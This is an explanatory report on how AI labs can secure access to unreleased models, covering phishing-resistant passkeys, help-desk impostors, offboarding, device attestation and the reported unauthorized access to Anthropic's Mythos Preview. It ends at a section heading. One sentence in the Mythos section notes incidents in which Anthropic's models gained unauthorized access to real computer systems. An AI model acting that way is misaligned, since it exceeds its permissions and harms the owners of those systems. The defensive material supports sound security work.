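A cloud account or password manager copies a synced passkey to the user's other devices. A device-bound passkey stays on the hardware that created it, either a separate security key or a chip built into the laptop. They resist fake pages equally well because both use the same origin check.

Synced and device-bound passkeys differ in where the private key can end up. A synced passkey created on a work laptop may also appear on the employee's personal tablet, which the lab can't inspect and may not know exists. Someone who takes over the employee's cloud account and gets through its recovery checks could also obtain a copy. The security of the employee's work account then depends partly on a consumer recovery process that the lab doesn't run.

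Synced passkeys are still much better than codes, and they are easier to recover than device-bound ones. An employee who loses a phone can restore a synced passkey on a new one, whereas the lab has to replace a lost device-bound passkey. That convenience is usually worth the risk of syncing for an ordinary website. It isn't worth it for a model that the lab may never release, especially since the lab employs the model's users and can give them a second key as a backup.

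A lab's server can refuse copyable passkeys when employees register them. WebAuthn Level 3, which became a finished standard on 25 August 2026, defines one flag that indicates whether a passkey can be copied and another that indicates whether a backup exists. But the authenticator sets these flags itself, so authenticator software could set them falsely.

The certificate from step 4 of registration is stronger evidence because the manufacturer vouches for it. Lang and colleagues recommended that each batch of devices share one certificate, which identifies the type of device but not its owner. The lab can then accept only approved types of device and block a batch if someone finds a flaw in it.

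### Google's study of account hijacking

The most detailed numbers come from Doerfler and colleagues at Google and New York University, who looked back at sign-ins to Google accounts between February and May 2018 and identified hijacking attempts. When a sign-in looked suspicious, Google demanded an extra proof, called a challenge. The sample contained 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular people. The prevention rate is the share of challenges that the attacker did not pass.

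| Challenge | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Last sign-in location | 10% ± 2 | Too few to report |
| App code | 94% ± 7 | Too few to report |
| Text-message code | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Prompt on the phone | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 28 | Both of two |

The last row needs care because its 28-point margin of error is consistent with a sample of only about a dozen attempts. Google's summary of the study, *New research* (2019), reported that "zero users that exclusively use security keys" fell victim to targeted phishing. That is true, but the paper mentions only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. The study is strong evidence that codes fail against determined attackers, but on its own it is weak evidence of how well keys resist them.

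The prompts did better than codes, but CISA ranks plain prompts below app codes. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that the prompts helped because they showed the attacker's location and device type, which a texted code did not. Their data are also from 2018, when attackers may not yet have used MFA fatigue much. CISA wrote its ranking in 2022, a month after the Uber breach. CISA's ranking is the better guide for a lab, since an attacker today would know to keep sending prompts.

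The study has other limits as a guide to employee sign-in. It covered consumer accounts that were challenged only when something looked wrong, whereas a lab would require the second proof routinely. It also counted a challenge as prevented if the attacker skipped it to try another kind, which happened in 38% of the text-code challenges that phishers met. Some of the attackers were groups that, according to Google, offer to break into one account for about $750. Anyone determined to get an unreleased model can spend more than that, so the study's prevention rates for targeted attacks are probably higher than a lab would see.

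### Google's own employees

Google had started giving its staff security keys before this study. Lang and colleagues report that it had given them to more than 50,000 employees, one for each computer, or about two per person. Many got a tiny key that stayed in the USB port, so signing in took one touch. In the period they examined, 3% of sign-ins with one-time codes failed and none with security keys did. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.

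The paper acknowledges that the security benefit can only be measured by what did not happen. The figure people usually quote came later, in 2018, when HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams* reported that all 85,000 workers used keys and that no accounts had been compromised since the rollout.

It isn't clear how long that period was. Krebs on Security (2018), a security news site, reported that Google employees relied on codes from a mobile app before 2017, but in Lang and colleagues' data, the vast majority of the company was already using keys by the end of 2015. Perhaps the keys became compulsory in 2017. Either way, the record covers at least a year and a half at a company that attackers had strong reasons to target.

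Google's rollout shows that a company far larger than most AI labs can require keys for everyone, and that its support costs went down. It can't show how many attacks the keys stopped, because it had no comparison group, Google was changing its other defences in the same years, and the company could count only the compromises it detected.

### Cloudflare's near miss

At Cloudflare, security keys stopped attackers who already had correct passwords, a case that Google's figures don't include. In July 2022, the same campaign that breached Twilio targeted Cloudflare, and three employees entered their usernames and passwords on a fake sign-in page. The attackers then tried those passwords on the real page, and Cloudflare's logs recorded sign-in attempts with the correct password but no security key.

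The other defences were too slow to prevent this. The attackers had registered the fake domain less than 40 minutes before sending the texts, so Cloudflare's monitoring for lookalike names hadn't detected it. Employees reported the messages almost at once and Cloudflare blocked the domain on company devices within minutes, but some people had already clicked. Cloudflare reset the three passwords about 47 minutes after the first reports, but at a company that used codes, the attackers would have needed only a minute or so to sign in.

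This is the clearest evidence that keys stop a relayed sign-in, because only the keys kept the attackers out of three accounts, but it is a single incident. The attackers' page was built to collect codes, and Cloudflare reports no attempt to get around the keys, for example by phoning its help desk. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits, though it doesn't make the keys.

After an employee entered the code, the fake page would have downloaded AnyDesk, a remote-access program, as it did elsewhere in the campaign. None of the three employees got that far, and Cloudflare believes its security software would have blocked the installation. If AnyDesk had been installed, the keys would have helped much less, because a key can't stop an intruder from working through a session the employee has already opened, as happened to Okta's contractor, or from copying the session token.

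An employee can also approve an attacker's request without realizing it. A security key has no screen to show what a touch will approve, so malware can start its own request and wait for the employee to touch the key out of habit. The countermeasures are mostly separate from the sign-in method. They are checks on the computer's health, bound tokens, and step-up checks, which at least force the intruder to wait for a person to respond.

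Okta's reports from 2026 show that attackers have put their effort into steering people through codes and prompts, and into finding ways around passkeys. The reports don't include success rates or count the attempts against each method, so we can't use them to update the percentages from 2018.

### Removing the weaker methods

The easiest way around a security key is to get the employee to use a weaker sign-in method. Many sign-in pages offer a link such as "try another way", and an attacker who relays the page can click it. The attacker then uses the fake page to tell the employee that the key isn't working and to ask for a texted code. This is a forced fallback, and it makes the account only as secure as its weakest enabled method. Based on Google's phishing data, the share of attacks blocked could fall from 100% to 10% if the fallback were a question about where the user last signed in.

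Companies keep fallback sign-in methods because people forget their security keys. When Doerfler and colleagues sampled two-factor sign-ins by legitimate users on familiar devices or networks, 67% of security-key challenges succeeded. Almost nobody who tried the key failed. In the other unsuccessful challenges, the user switched to a different method or gave up. An employer can reduce the number of forgotten keys by issuing each employee two, but some employees will still arrive without either.

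The gateway to unreleased models should accept only device-bound passkeys, even if less sensitive systems accept other sign-in methods. Making passkeys the default isn't enough, because an attacker will choose a weaker method if one is available. The lab should set the requirement in the identity provider's policy for the gateway and delete text codes, app codes and push approval from the accounts that can reach it. Google's system for consumer accounts already took part of this approach in 2018. It did not let a user who failed one challenge switch to a weaker class of challenge, even if that temporarily locked out a genuine user.

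Attackers have also started using the move to passkeys as a cover story. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes callers who, since April 2026, have told employees that they must register a new passkey for their Microsoft account. Fake pages collect the password and whatever weaker proof of identity the account accepts. While the employee goes through a fake passkey registration, the attacker probably adds their own passkey to the real account. Bordjiba infers this last step from the design of the pages and had not directly observed a compromised Microsoft account.

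The attack works only if someone can use a weaker sign-in method to add a stronger one. A lab can prevent it by requiring an existing security key and a managed device before anyone adds another key. The lab then needs a safe way to get the first key to the employee.

A large company can't always switch everyone at once. CISA suggests starting with groups such as the help desk and system administrators, and with single sign-on, which usually supports these keys already. Older internal tools may not support them. Cloudflare solved this by putting an access proxy in front of every application and requiring the key at the proxy. A lab can do the same for its chat page and any older route to the same models, so that employees can't use any of them without a key.

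## Issuing keys, replacing lost ones and removing people

A security key shows only that the person signing in holds a registered device, not that the lab gave the device to the right person. The lab therefore has to verify an employee's identity before issuing their first key, and again whenever they report having lost every key. An impostor who passes either check gets a genuine key, and every later sign-in will look normal.

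Labs have disclosed little about how they handle this for staff, so the procedure below is a recommendation. Parts of it follow a rule OpenAI has published for some outside users.

### Issuing the first two keys

The simplest way to issue keys is in person at the office. Someone from IT checks the new employee's passport against the hiring record, hands over two keys and watches the employee register both on a company laptop. The manager who interviewed the employee should be there too, because a passport check won't show whether someone else did the interviews.

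Issuing keys to remote hires is harder. Flying them in requires a ticket and a day or two. It is cheaper to post the keys and open registration for an hour after a video call in which the manager recognises the new colleague, but parcels get lost and people can fake live video. A reasonable compromise is to accept remotely issued keys for email and ordinary tools but withhold access to unreleased models until the first visit, since few people need those models in their first week.

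Until employees register their first key, they have to sign in with something weaker, usually a one-time code. That code should expire quickly, work only on the lab-supplied laptop, and stop working once the employee has registered both keys.

The employee should register both keys at the same time, since adding a key later ought to require an existing one. The employee can leave a small key in the laptop and keep the spare elsewhere, preferably not in the laptop bag. IT should record who has each key so that it can cancel a lost one and leave the other working.

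IT then deletes the weaker methods, including those that exist only for recovery. Recovery by email makes little sense for employees because their work mailbox usually requires the same single sign-on, so a locked-out employee can't read the message. If the message goes to a personal address instead, anyone who breaks into that mailbox can get into the lab's systems.

### What callers have obtained from help desks

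Deleting these methods achieves little if a help-desk worker can put them back for anyone who phones. In August 2023 Okta warned that callers had persuaded the IT service desks of several US customers to reset every MFA method on highly privileged accounts. The callers, who seemed to already have the passwords or a way around them, then took over administrator accounts and used them to impersonate other people inside the company. Hardware keys on those accounts would not have helped, because the desk could remove a key as easily as an app.

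The consumer goods company Clorox described a cruder deception, also from August 2023, in a lawsuit it filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. According to the complaint, which quotes from the calls, a man phoned and said he had no password and couldn't connect, and the agent gave him one. The help desk also reset his MFA at his request and changed the phone number that received the employee's texted codes. Clorox says that nobody checked who he was, and that he repeated the deception with an IT security employee's account. It puts its losses at about $380 million. These are Clorox's allegations, and Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks and not to manage its security.

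Training might have stopped the second caller, since even a basic question could have exposed him. It is less effective against the first kind of caller, who may know the employee's manager, start date and employee number. It is safer to make it impossible for any single agent at the desk to reset a key, however convincing the caller is.

### OpenAI's passkey rule as a model

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted outside security researchers models that are better at cybersecurity work, and refuse less of it, than those on ordinary accounts. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey to keep that access. This rule doesn't cover OpenAI's employees, and it isn't evidence of how they sign in.

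Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes two separate controls. The verification company Persona first runs identity checks, including a government ID check, to connect a real person to the account. The passkey then protects the account at each sign-in. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but with the standard level of model access. A lab could similarly let an employee whose keys are missing keep email and the calendar and lose access only to the unreleased models.

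Members also have to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting OpenAI first offered to ChatGPT users in April (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). It turns off passwords and removes recovery by email and text message. According to OpenAI's help page, *Advanced Account Security*, users set up at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices, and save single-use recovery keys. Entering a recovery key starts a 48-hour wait before the account unlocks.

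When Advanced Account Security is on, OpenAI's support staff can explain the options, but they can't reset a password, add or remove a sign-in method, or turn the setting off. They can do more for an ordinary account, where a user who is locked out of MFA can go through a verification process that takes up to a few days and then get an email login that works once. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) connects the stricter rule to how often attackers take over accounts by deceiving support staff.

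A lab should tighten the scheme in three places before using it for staff.

According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, OpenAI requires one of a user's two passkeys to be a hardware key but allows the other to be software. A software passkey may sync to other devices, so a lab should require both passkeys to be device-bound.

Recovery keys are another weak point, because anyone who has one can use it and an attacker can steal one with a fake page. The 48-hour wait helps if the real owner learns that recovery has begun and can stop it. An employer can do without recovery keys because it can meet its users in person.

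A ChatGPT user can switch the setting off, which brings back passwords, texted codes and email recovery. (Forrester calls the loss of email and text recovery permanent, but according to OpenAI's help page, it isn't.) A program member who switched it off would presumably drop to standard access. Employees shouldn't be able to turn this setting off.

Under the April announcement, organisations in the program can instead attest that their own single sign-on includes phishing-resistant sign-in. This spares a company from managing hundreds of separate ChatGPT accounts, but OpenAI then relies on the company's word and on how the company's help desk handles callers' requests.

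### Objections to compulsory hardware keys

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, objects that organizations have to buy keys, ship them and replace lost ones, much as companies once did with code-generating tokens. This is a fair objection, but it matters less for a lab's own staff than for a public program. Google's support costs fell when it gave its employees keys, and even an expensive key costs little compared with an AI researcher's salary.

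Availability is a more serious problem for outside users. Forrester warns that a hardware rule could exclude whole countries where people can't get keys. On the day the rule took effect, Yubico (2026), which makes the keys OpenAI sells at a discount, extended that offer to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. Members can also use any other compatible key, so some people in countries without the offer can still comply. But a researcher with no reliable supplier loses access. A lab can post keys to staff abroad or hand them over at the next visit, and should keep a few spares in each office.

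Some people find the keys hard to use. Forrester mentions limited dexterity and limited vision, and a key that sits almost flush with the laptop is awkward for anyone with a tremor. Some phones also lack the right port. A lab should let employees choose among several approved options, such as a larger key, a key they tap against a reader, or a passkey tied to the laptop's chip and unlocked with a face or fingerprint. All of these can be device-bound, so nobody needs an exemption to go back to texted codes.

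Forrester suggests keeping a software passkey on the device, syncing it through a password manager and continuously checking how the user behaves. That would be more convenient and would suit most company systems, but the gateway to an unreleased model shouldn't accept a synced passkey.

### When an employee loses a key

If one key is missing, the employee signs in with the other, reports the loss and registers a replacement. IT cancels the missing key, ends the account's open sessions and checks for sign-ins since the employee last had the key. The main benefit of a second key is that the help desk never has to verify a caller's identity in this situation, so employees should replace a lost key within days instead of relying on the spare.

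Losing both keys is rare if people do that. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees with two keys each, and each key has a 5% chance of going missing in a year. The lab then replaces about 200 keys a year. If each replacement takes a week, the chance that the employee loses the other key during that week is about 0.1% (5% divided by 52). Across 200 replacements, that is roughly 0.2 cases a year, or one employee locked out every five years. The percentages are invented, and the real number will be higher because some people keep both keys in the same bag. Even at fifty times that rate, the lab would have only ten cases a year, so it could use a slow and strict procedure for them.

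| How the lab identifies someone with no keys | What an impostor needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Employee number or personal questions | Facts that criminals can buy or look up | Almost nothing |
| Calling back the number on file | Control of the phone number, for example through a SIM swap | A few minutes |
| Video call with the employee's manager | A convincing live fake, or a manager who barely knows the employee | Two people's time and perhaps half a day's wait |
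| Visit to an office with an identity document | A forged document and a good resemblance | Travel, and possibly days without access |

For unreleased models, the lab should require the visit. The video call is enough for email and other ordinary systems if the software blocks the reset until a second person approves it. Without this check, an attacker could get a reset by bribing one agent, and Lapsus$ did pay employees and contractors for help. The lab should also notify the employee and their manager on every channel it has for them before the new key works.

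Executives need the same rule as everyone else. An impostor calling the help desk most wants their accounts, and a junior agent will find executives the hardest callers to refuse.

### Changing and ending access

People change teams more often than they leave the lab, and they rarely report access they no longer need. An evaluator who moves to the sales team may keep permission to query three unreleased models because nobody removed it. The lab can tie each permission to a role or project, so that recording a transfer in the personnel system removes it automatically, and can also give it an end date. Expiry will sometimes interrupt people's work, and managers who receive too many renewal requests approve them without reading them. Reviewing permissions every quarter for the most sensitive models, and once or twice a year for the rest, seems a tolerable balance.

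A company may also have to change someone's access because of their nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order covered people abroad and non-citizens in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It said it had no other practical way to enforce limits by nationality, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*.

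The obstacle was probably the customers, since an employer normally has records of its employees' citizenship or right to work. But those records are no use within 90 minutes if they are in a personnel system that the gateway can't read. A lab that might receive such an order should be able to suspend a defined group of staff from one model and leave the others working. It should keep the underlying personal data out of the gateway, which needs only each person's eligibility status.

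When somebody leaves, the order of the steps matters:

1. Disable the account at the identity provider, which prevents new sign-ins.
2. End every open session, because a session that began in the morning may outlive the account.
3. Cancel API keys and other credentials that the person created or could read.
4. Remove their security keys from the account and collect the laptop.

An employee who resigns can keep working until the last afternoon, though the lab may want to withdraw access to the most sensitive models earlier. If the lab dismisses someone, it should complete the first three steps during the dismissal meeting. The third step tends to break things, since an overnight test may run on the leaver's personal API key. The disruption is worth accepting, and the lab can reduce it by not letting shared jobs depend on one person's credentials.

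Contractors are the hardest to remove because the lab may not know when they leave their employer. Each contractor should have a sponsor inside the lab and a named account that expires on a set date unless the sponsor extends it. The lab should also require the agency to report departures within a day. These measures don't work if several agency workers share an account, because the lab can't remove one person's access or tell from its logs who did what.

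### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because it can find and exploit software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* has the longest public extract from that report. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub for details that companies have left exposed. One member had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through contract work for another company. The data breach at Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic used for other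 models, and the group used it to guess where Mythos was. They then gave Mythos harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, to avoid attracting attention.

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. Its statement, as The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* quotes it, compares with Bloomberg's report as follows:

| Question | Bloomberg's report | Anthropic's statement |
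|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes, with regular use since 7 April | The company was investigating a report "claiming unauthorised access" |
| By what route? | A contractor's existing access and a guessed address | The claim concerned "one of our third-party vendor environments" |
| How far did it go? | The group also had other unreleased Anthropic models | No evidence of access beyond the vendor environment or any effect on core systems |
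| What did the group do? | Harmless tasks, no cybersecurity prompts | Not addressed |

Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person but also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The account of how they got it and of their harmless intentions depends much more on that person's word. The two versions of how far the access went can both be true, because a vendor that evaluates models may have several unreleased ones in its environment.

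Later reporting has not settled the matter. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. The contractors in Anthropic's risk report had access to the model for about as long as the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. But they may not be the group Bloomberg described, because its account doesn't mention the flaw that gave the contractors an API key.

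In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (June 2026), Albergotti cited a person familiar with the matter who said the government suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company. Nolan does not link the suspected use to the Discord channel. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) responds to separate incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

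Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was expanding access to the model to a total of about 200 organisations. Each organisation adds more people, and Anthropic can't see for itself when they join or leave.

### When the person with the credential takes part

Most of the controls described so far assume that the employee or contractor is on the lab's side. If Bloomberg's source is right, the contractor in this case belonged to the group, so nobody needed to deceive them, and they could have signed in normally with a security key.

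The reports don't make clear how the group shared the access, so it is uncertain how much a hardware key would have helped. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) refers to the member's "credentials", while the extract on Slashdot mentions only that the person had access. If the contractor passed around a password or an API key, compulsory hardware keys and managed devices would have kept the others from using it on their own computers. These controls would have made no difference if the contractor signed in and typed the others' prompts, or shared a screen.

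A separate permission for each model would have helped in both situations, as long as the contractor's job didn't include Mythos. The Next Web calls the case a vendor security failure as much as a failure in governing the model, because the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's. That is fair regarding the contractor's conduct, but the model still answered the requests. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE that the breach took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". A less predictable address would have slowed the group down, but addresses leak, as the Mercor breach showed.

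Prompt offboarding might also have been enough. The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed, but the extract on Slashdot says the person had "performed contract work" for a company. If that work was already over, an end date on the account would have ended access through it before Mythos was announced.

A monitor that looks only for dangerous requests would miss the group, which chose harmless prompts. The lab should instead check why each person is using a particular model. If an evaluator assigned to one model sends a first request to another model on the day that second model becomes public, the security team should call the evaluator, even if the request is for a bakery's website. The lab can also set up decoy model names that it gives to nobody, so that any request for one shows that someone is guessing names.

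An evaluator who is assigned to Mythos and lets friends use it would pass all of these checks. The lab can limit the harm by keeping assignments short and capping the number of requests, and it can warn evaluators that its logs identify each person by name. The Discord group evidently worried about detection, so the warning might deter some people.

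## Checking the device as well as the person

A hardware security key works in any computer with the right port, including one infected with malware, so the lab can't learn anything about the computer from a successful sign-in. Before the gateway gives access to an unreleased model, it must also check that the computer is one the lab knows and that it is in good condition.

The lab should let a device reach unreleased models only if it is both known to the lab and fully patched. A lab laptop that has spent a month in a drawer is known but out of date. An employee's new home computer may have every update, but the lab has no record of it. Being fully patched means little on its own, because an attacker can buy a new laptop and update it.

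### Recognising the lab's own machines

A laptop usually proves its identity with a device certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular machine. The matching private key stays in a security chip inside the laptop, such as a TPM (trusted platform module) or, on a Mac, the Secure Enclave. When the laptop connects, it signs a fresh challenge with that key. A security key does much the same at sign-in, but the laptop's key identifies a computer and nobody has to touch anything. A serial number isn't proof, because anyone can read it off the case and send it from another computer.

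How reliably a device certificate identifies a computer depends on where the private key is stored. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard for issuing device certificates, distinguishes security chips from key stores that only the operating system protects. The maker of a chip can guarantee that nobody can export the key. If only the operating system protects the key, malware that controls the operating system may be able to copy it, and the attacker's own computer can then pass as the employee's.

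The lab therefore needs proof, when it issues the certificate, that the key is in a chip and that the laptop is its own. Apple offers a system for this, called Managed Device Attestation. An attestation is a signed statement about a device that rests on its hardware. The process works roughly like this:

1. The laptop asks the lab's certificate server for a certificate, and the server replies with a random token.
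2. The Secure Enclave creates a key pair, and the laptop asks Apple's servers for an attestation that includes a hash of the token.
3. Apple's servers trace the request back to a certificate that Apple issued when it made the chip, and then sign the attestation.
4. The lab's server checks Apple's signature and the hash, and looks up the laptop's serial number in the lab's inventory.
5. If the inventory record is in order, the server issues the certificate.

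The Secure Enclave derives the private key from values unique to that chip, so a copy of the disk is useless in another Mac. Erasing the Mac destroys the key, and even a full backup can't restore it.

The inventory in step 4 lists every machine the lab owns, with its assigned user and status. Google's original design issued certificates only to devices with a correct inventory record, according to a Chinese translation of its papers, *BeyondCorp* (2020). Because people mistype serial numbers, Google uses barcode scanners and suppliers' digital manifests where it can, and it won't install an operating system on a new machine until the record is correct (Google, 2019). After a repair, a laptop with a new main board may no longer match its record.

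Recording each device's assigned user also lets the gateway refuse a sign-in when someone uses Alice's security key on Bob's laptop. This would be a nuisance for email, because people do borrow computers, but it is reasonable for unreleased models.

The inventory also has to reflect losses quickly. Google makes employees report a lost or stolen device before they can get a replacement, as King, Janosko and colleagues explain in *BeyondCorp* (2018). Any machine missing from the inventory should have no access by default. The US National Security Agency recommends this to defence organisations. *Device Pillar*, part of the agency's implementation guidelines, describes a contractor who tries to connect a personal device. The network blocks it and alerts the security team. The alert is worth copying because an unknown computer presenting a valid employee sign-in may belong to an attacker.

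### From the laptop's condition to a level of access

The second question is about device posture, the security state of the machine. Typical signals are the operating system version, missing patches, disk encryption, whether the security software is running, what other software is installed, and the result of the last scan.

Google has published the most detailed account of how to turn such signals into decisions. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes two main components. The Device Inventory Service collected data about each machine from more than 15 sources, at about three million changes a day. Some of the data, such as the patch level, was collected automatically, and IT staff entered the rest by hand, such as the assigned owner. The Trust Inferer then used dozens of these fields to work out the highest trust tier the machine could have. It recalculated the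 tier whenever the machine's state changed or the machine stopped sending updates.

Joining the records was difficult because one system might list a laptop by its serial number, another by the serial number of its disk, and a third by its certificate. Google chose the certificate as the lasting identifier. If somebody installs a laptop's certificate on a second machine, the service detects that the other identifiers don't match and lowers the trust tiers.

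Each application has a minimum tier. For a model, the rule is:

*allow the request only if the device's tier ≥ the model's minimum tier, and the person has permission for the model*

A device's tier limits which models can be reached from it, and the access proxy in front of the model enforces that limit. The user also needs permission for the model, however well maintained the laptop is. Even a senior researcher can't reach the most sensitive model from a neglected laptop.

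Google at first treated a machine's certificate as proof that the machine could be trusted, and issued certificates only to machines that met its requirements. Ladenheim and King (2019) explain in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* why this worked badly. If certificates last a year, a new security requirement can take a year to reach every machine, but if they last a day, employees have to keep renewing them. And when a machine falls behind on patches, the company can only revoke its certificate, which cuts off access to everything, including the update server the machine needs. Google now uses the certificate only to identify the machine and evaluates trust separately, as often as it chooses.

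It began with four tiers and cut them to three for most devices, because employees couldn't work out which of the two middle tiers they needed. A lab can manage with three as well, plus a repair state for machines that it recognises but doesn't currently trust. King and colleagues call this state "Identified". A lab's version might look like this, with each row adding to the one above:

| Device tier | What the device needs | The most it can open |
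|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Nothing | Public models, through the public website |
| Identified (repair only) | A valid device certificate and an inventory record in good standing | Update and repair services |
| Basic | A supported operating system, disk encryption, and a posture report from the past day | Public models connected to internal documents and tools |
| High | Attested secure boot, critical patches installed within three days, security software running, all required settings, and a report from the past hour | Unreleased models |

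The time limits are illustrative, though Osborn and colleagues also mention "a few business days" for the latest operating system update at a high tier. At higher tiers, they ask for more frequent proof that the user is present, so the most trusted devices have the shortest-lived credentials.

Suppose an evaluator returns from three weeks' holiday and opens a laptop that has missed a critical patch. The laptop drops to the Identified tier, so the chat page for the unreleased model refuses the request and links to instructions. The evaluator installs the patch and restarts, and the laptop's next report restores it to the High tier without any work by the help desk. Ladenheim and King report that at Google the engineers who write a rule must also write the steps for fixing a violation, a practice other companies would do well to copy.

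### What a laptop reports and what its hardware attests

Most posture data come from a program on the laptop, usually called an agent (not an AI agent), that reads the settings and sends them to the lab. Anyone who controls the operating system can change what the agent reads, alter its report before it leaves the laptop, or replace the agent with a program that always reports a healthy machine. Signing the report with the device key shows which laptop sent it, but the contents may still be false because the chip will sign whatever the operating system gives it.

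Attestation makes a few facts about a device hard for malware to fake. For a recent Mac, Apple's servers will sign a statement of its serial number, its operating system version, its secure boot setting (which controls what the machine may load when it starts), and whether it allows third-party extensions to the core of the operating system. Malware can't forge Apple's signature on a false version number.

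But the list is short. It doesn't cover disk encryption, the security software or the programs the employee has installed, so the lab still depends on the agent for those. Attested secure boot makes the agent's report more believable because it shows that the machine started with a genuine operating system, but malware can still arrive after startup. In a forum thread, *way to attest that a Secure Enclave key is hardware-bound on macOS*, an Apple engineer points out that Apple's documentation for a related service, App Attest, warns that the service "can’t definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system".

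Attestations also go out of date. To rule out an old one, the lab can send a random code and require a new attestation that contains it. Outside certificate issuance, Apple currently allows one new attestation per device every seven days, and the device answers other requests with a stored copy, so a gateway can't get a new attestation with every prompt. Apple suggests requesting one after a change such as a system update, and occasionally at random to catch a compromised machine.

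When an attestation fails, the lab can't find out why. The network may have dropped the request, or Apple's servers may have refused to sign, but only the device could report the cause, and a compromised device could report a false one. For unreleased models, the lab should lower the laptop's tier until an attestation succeeds, and someone from IT should examine the machine in person after repeated failures.

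Suppliers describe these systems with terms from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. The attester (the laptop) produces evidence, a verifier checks it against a policy, and the relying party (the gateway) acts on the result. Anyone assessing a product should ask which of its signals the hardware attests and which come only from the agent.

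Large companies use attestation on staff computers. A speaker biography published by SecureWorld, a security conference, credits the Meta engineer Venkatesh Gopal with deploying attestation across the company's employee devices on several operating systems. Meta also builds AI models, but the biography doesn't connect attestation with access to them.

Not every machine can attest, so Weeks and colleagues let a certificate server accept some other proof from those that can't. A lab can therefore see how many of its machines are ready to attest before it requires them all to. As with fallback sign-in methods, the lab should later stop accepting the weaker proof, starting with the machines that can reach unreleased models.

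### Old data and exceptions

At Google, new data usually reached the gateways in less than a second, but some sources were queried only periodically, and their data took several minutes. Longer delays tend to come from the laptop, because it sends nothing while closed. On Monday morning, its last healthy report may date from Friday afternoon, so the lab needs a limit on the age of a report, as in the table above. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Device Pillar* (2023) likewise says that a device must pass a current check even if it was granted access before.

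Incorrect data can do as much damage as old data. According to Google's guide to device inventories, *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world*, a company should expect to have ten or more sources of information about a single device, and should expect them to disagree. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. A bug in a new rule can also lock people out, so Google first runs the rule for 30 days without enforcing it and monitors how many people would lose access. Ladenheim and King also advise setting an alarm for when many machines lose trust at once.

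Some machines need an exception to the rules, such as a test laptop that must run an old operating system. King and colleagues want every exception to have a time limit, and they treat one that people keep renewing as a sign that the rule isn't working. I would be stricter than this for unreleased models.

 A laptop that needs an exception should stay at the Basic tier, and a researcher who needs both can have a second laptop.

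Grace periods carry a similar risk. Google lets a machine keep its access for a while after it falls behind on a non-critical patch, so people don't lose access in the middle of a meeting. The same leniency for a critical patch would leave a vulnerable laptop connected to the model when attackers are most likely to exploit the flaw.

### Personal phones and contractors' computers

To protect the user's privacy, Apple's User Enrollment mode leaves the serial number and hardware identifier out of a device's attestation. An employer can then confirm some facts about a personal phone but can't match it to an inventory record. That is fair to the employee, but it is also a good reason not to let personal phones access unreleased models. If staff need to query those models from a phone, the lab can issue one. Osborn and colleagues found phones easier to bring into tiered access than other platforms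 because phones rely on fewer old protocols.

Contractors' machines need extra care because the Uber and Okta breaches both involved one. The safest option is to send each contractor a lab laptop. A lab can't do that for 50,000 feedback workers, but it can for the much smaller number who need access to an unreleased model.

Accepting the agency's own managed laptops is cheaper, but then the lab relies on the agency's inventory and posture reports. Another common option is a virtual desktop, where the contractor uses their own computer to view and control a machine that the lab runs. This makes it harder to copy files in bulk, but malware on the contractor's computer can still watch the screen and type prompts. The posture check passes anyway because it examines the lab's machine.

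### The TanStack incident at OpenAI

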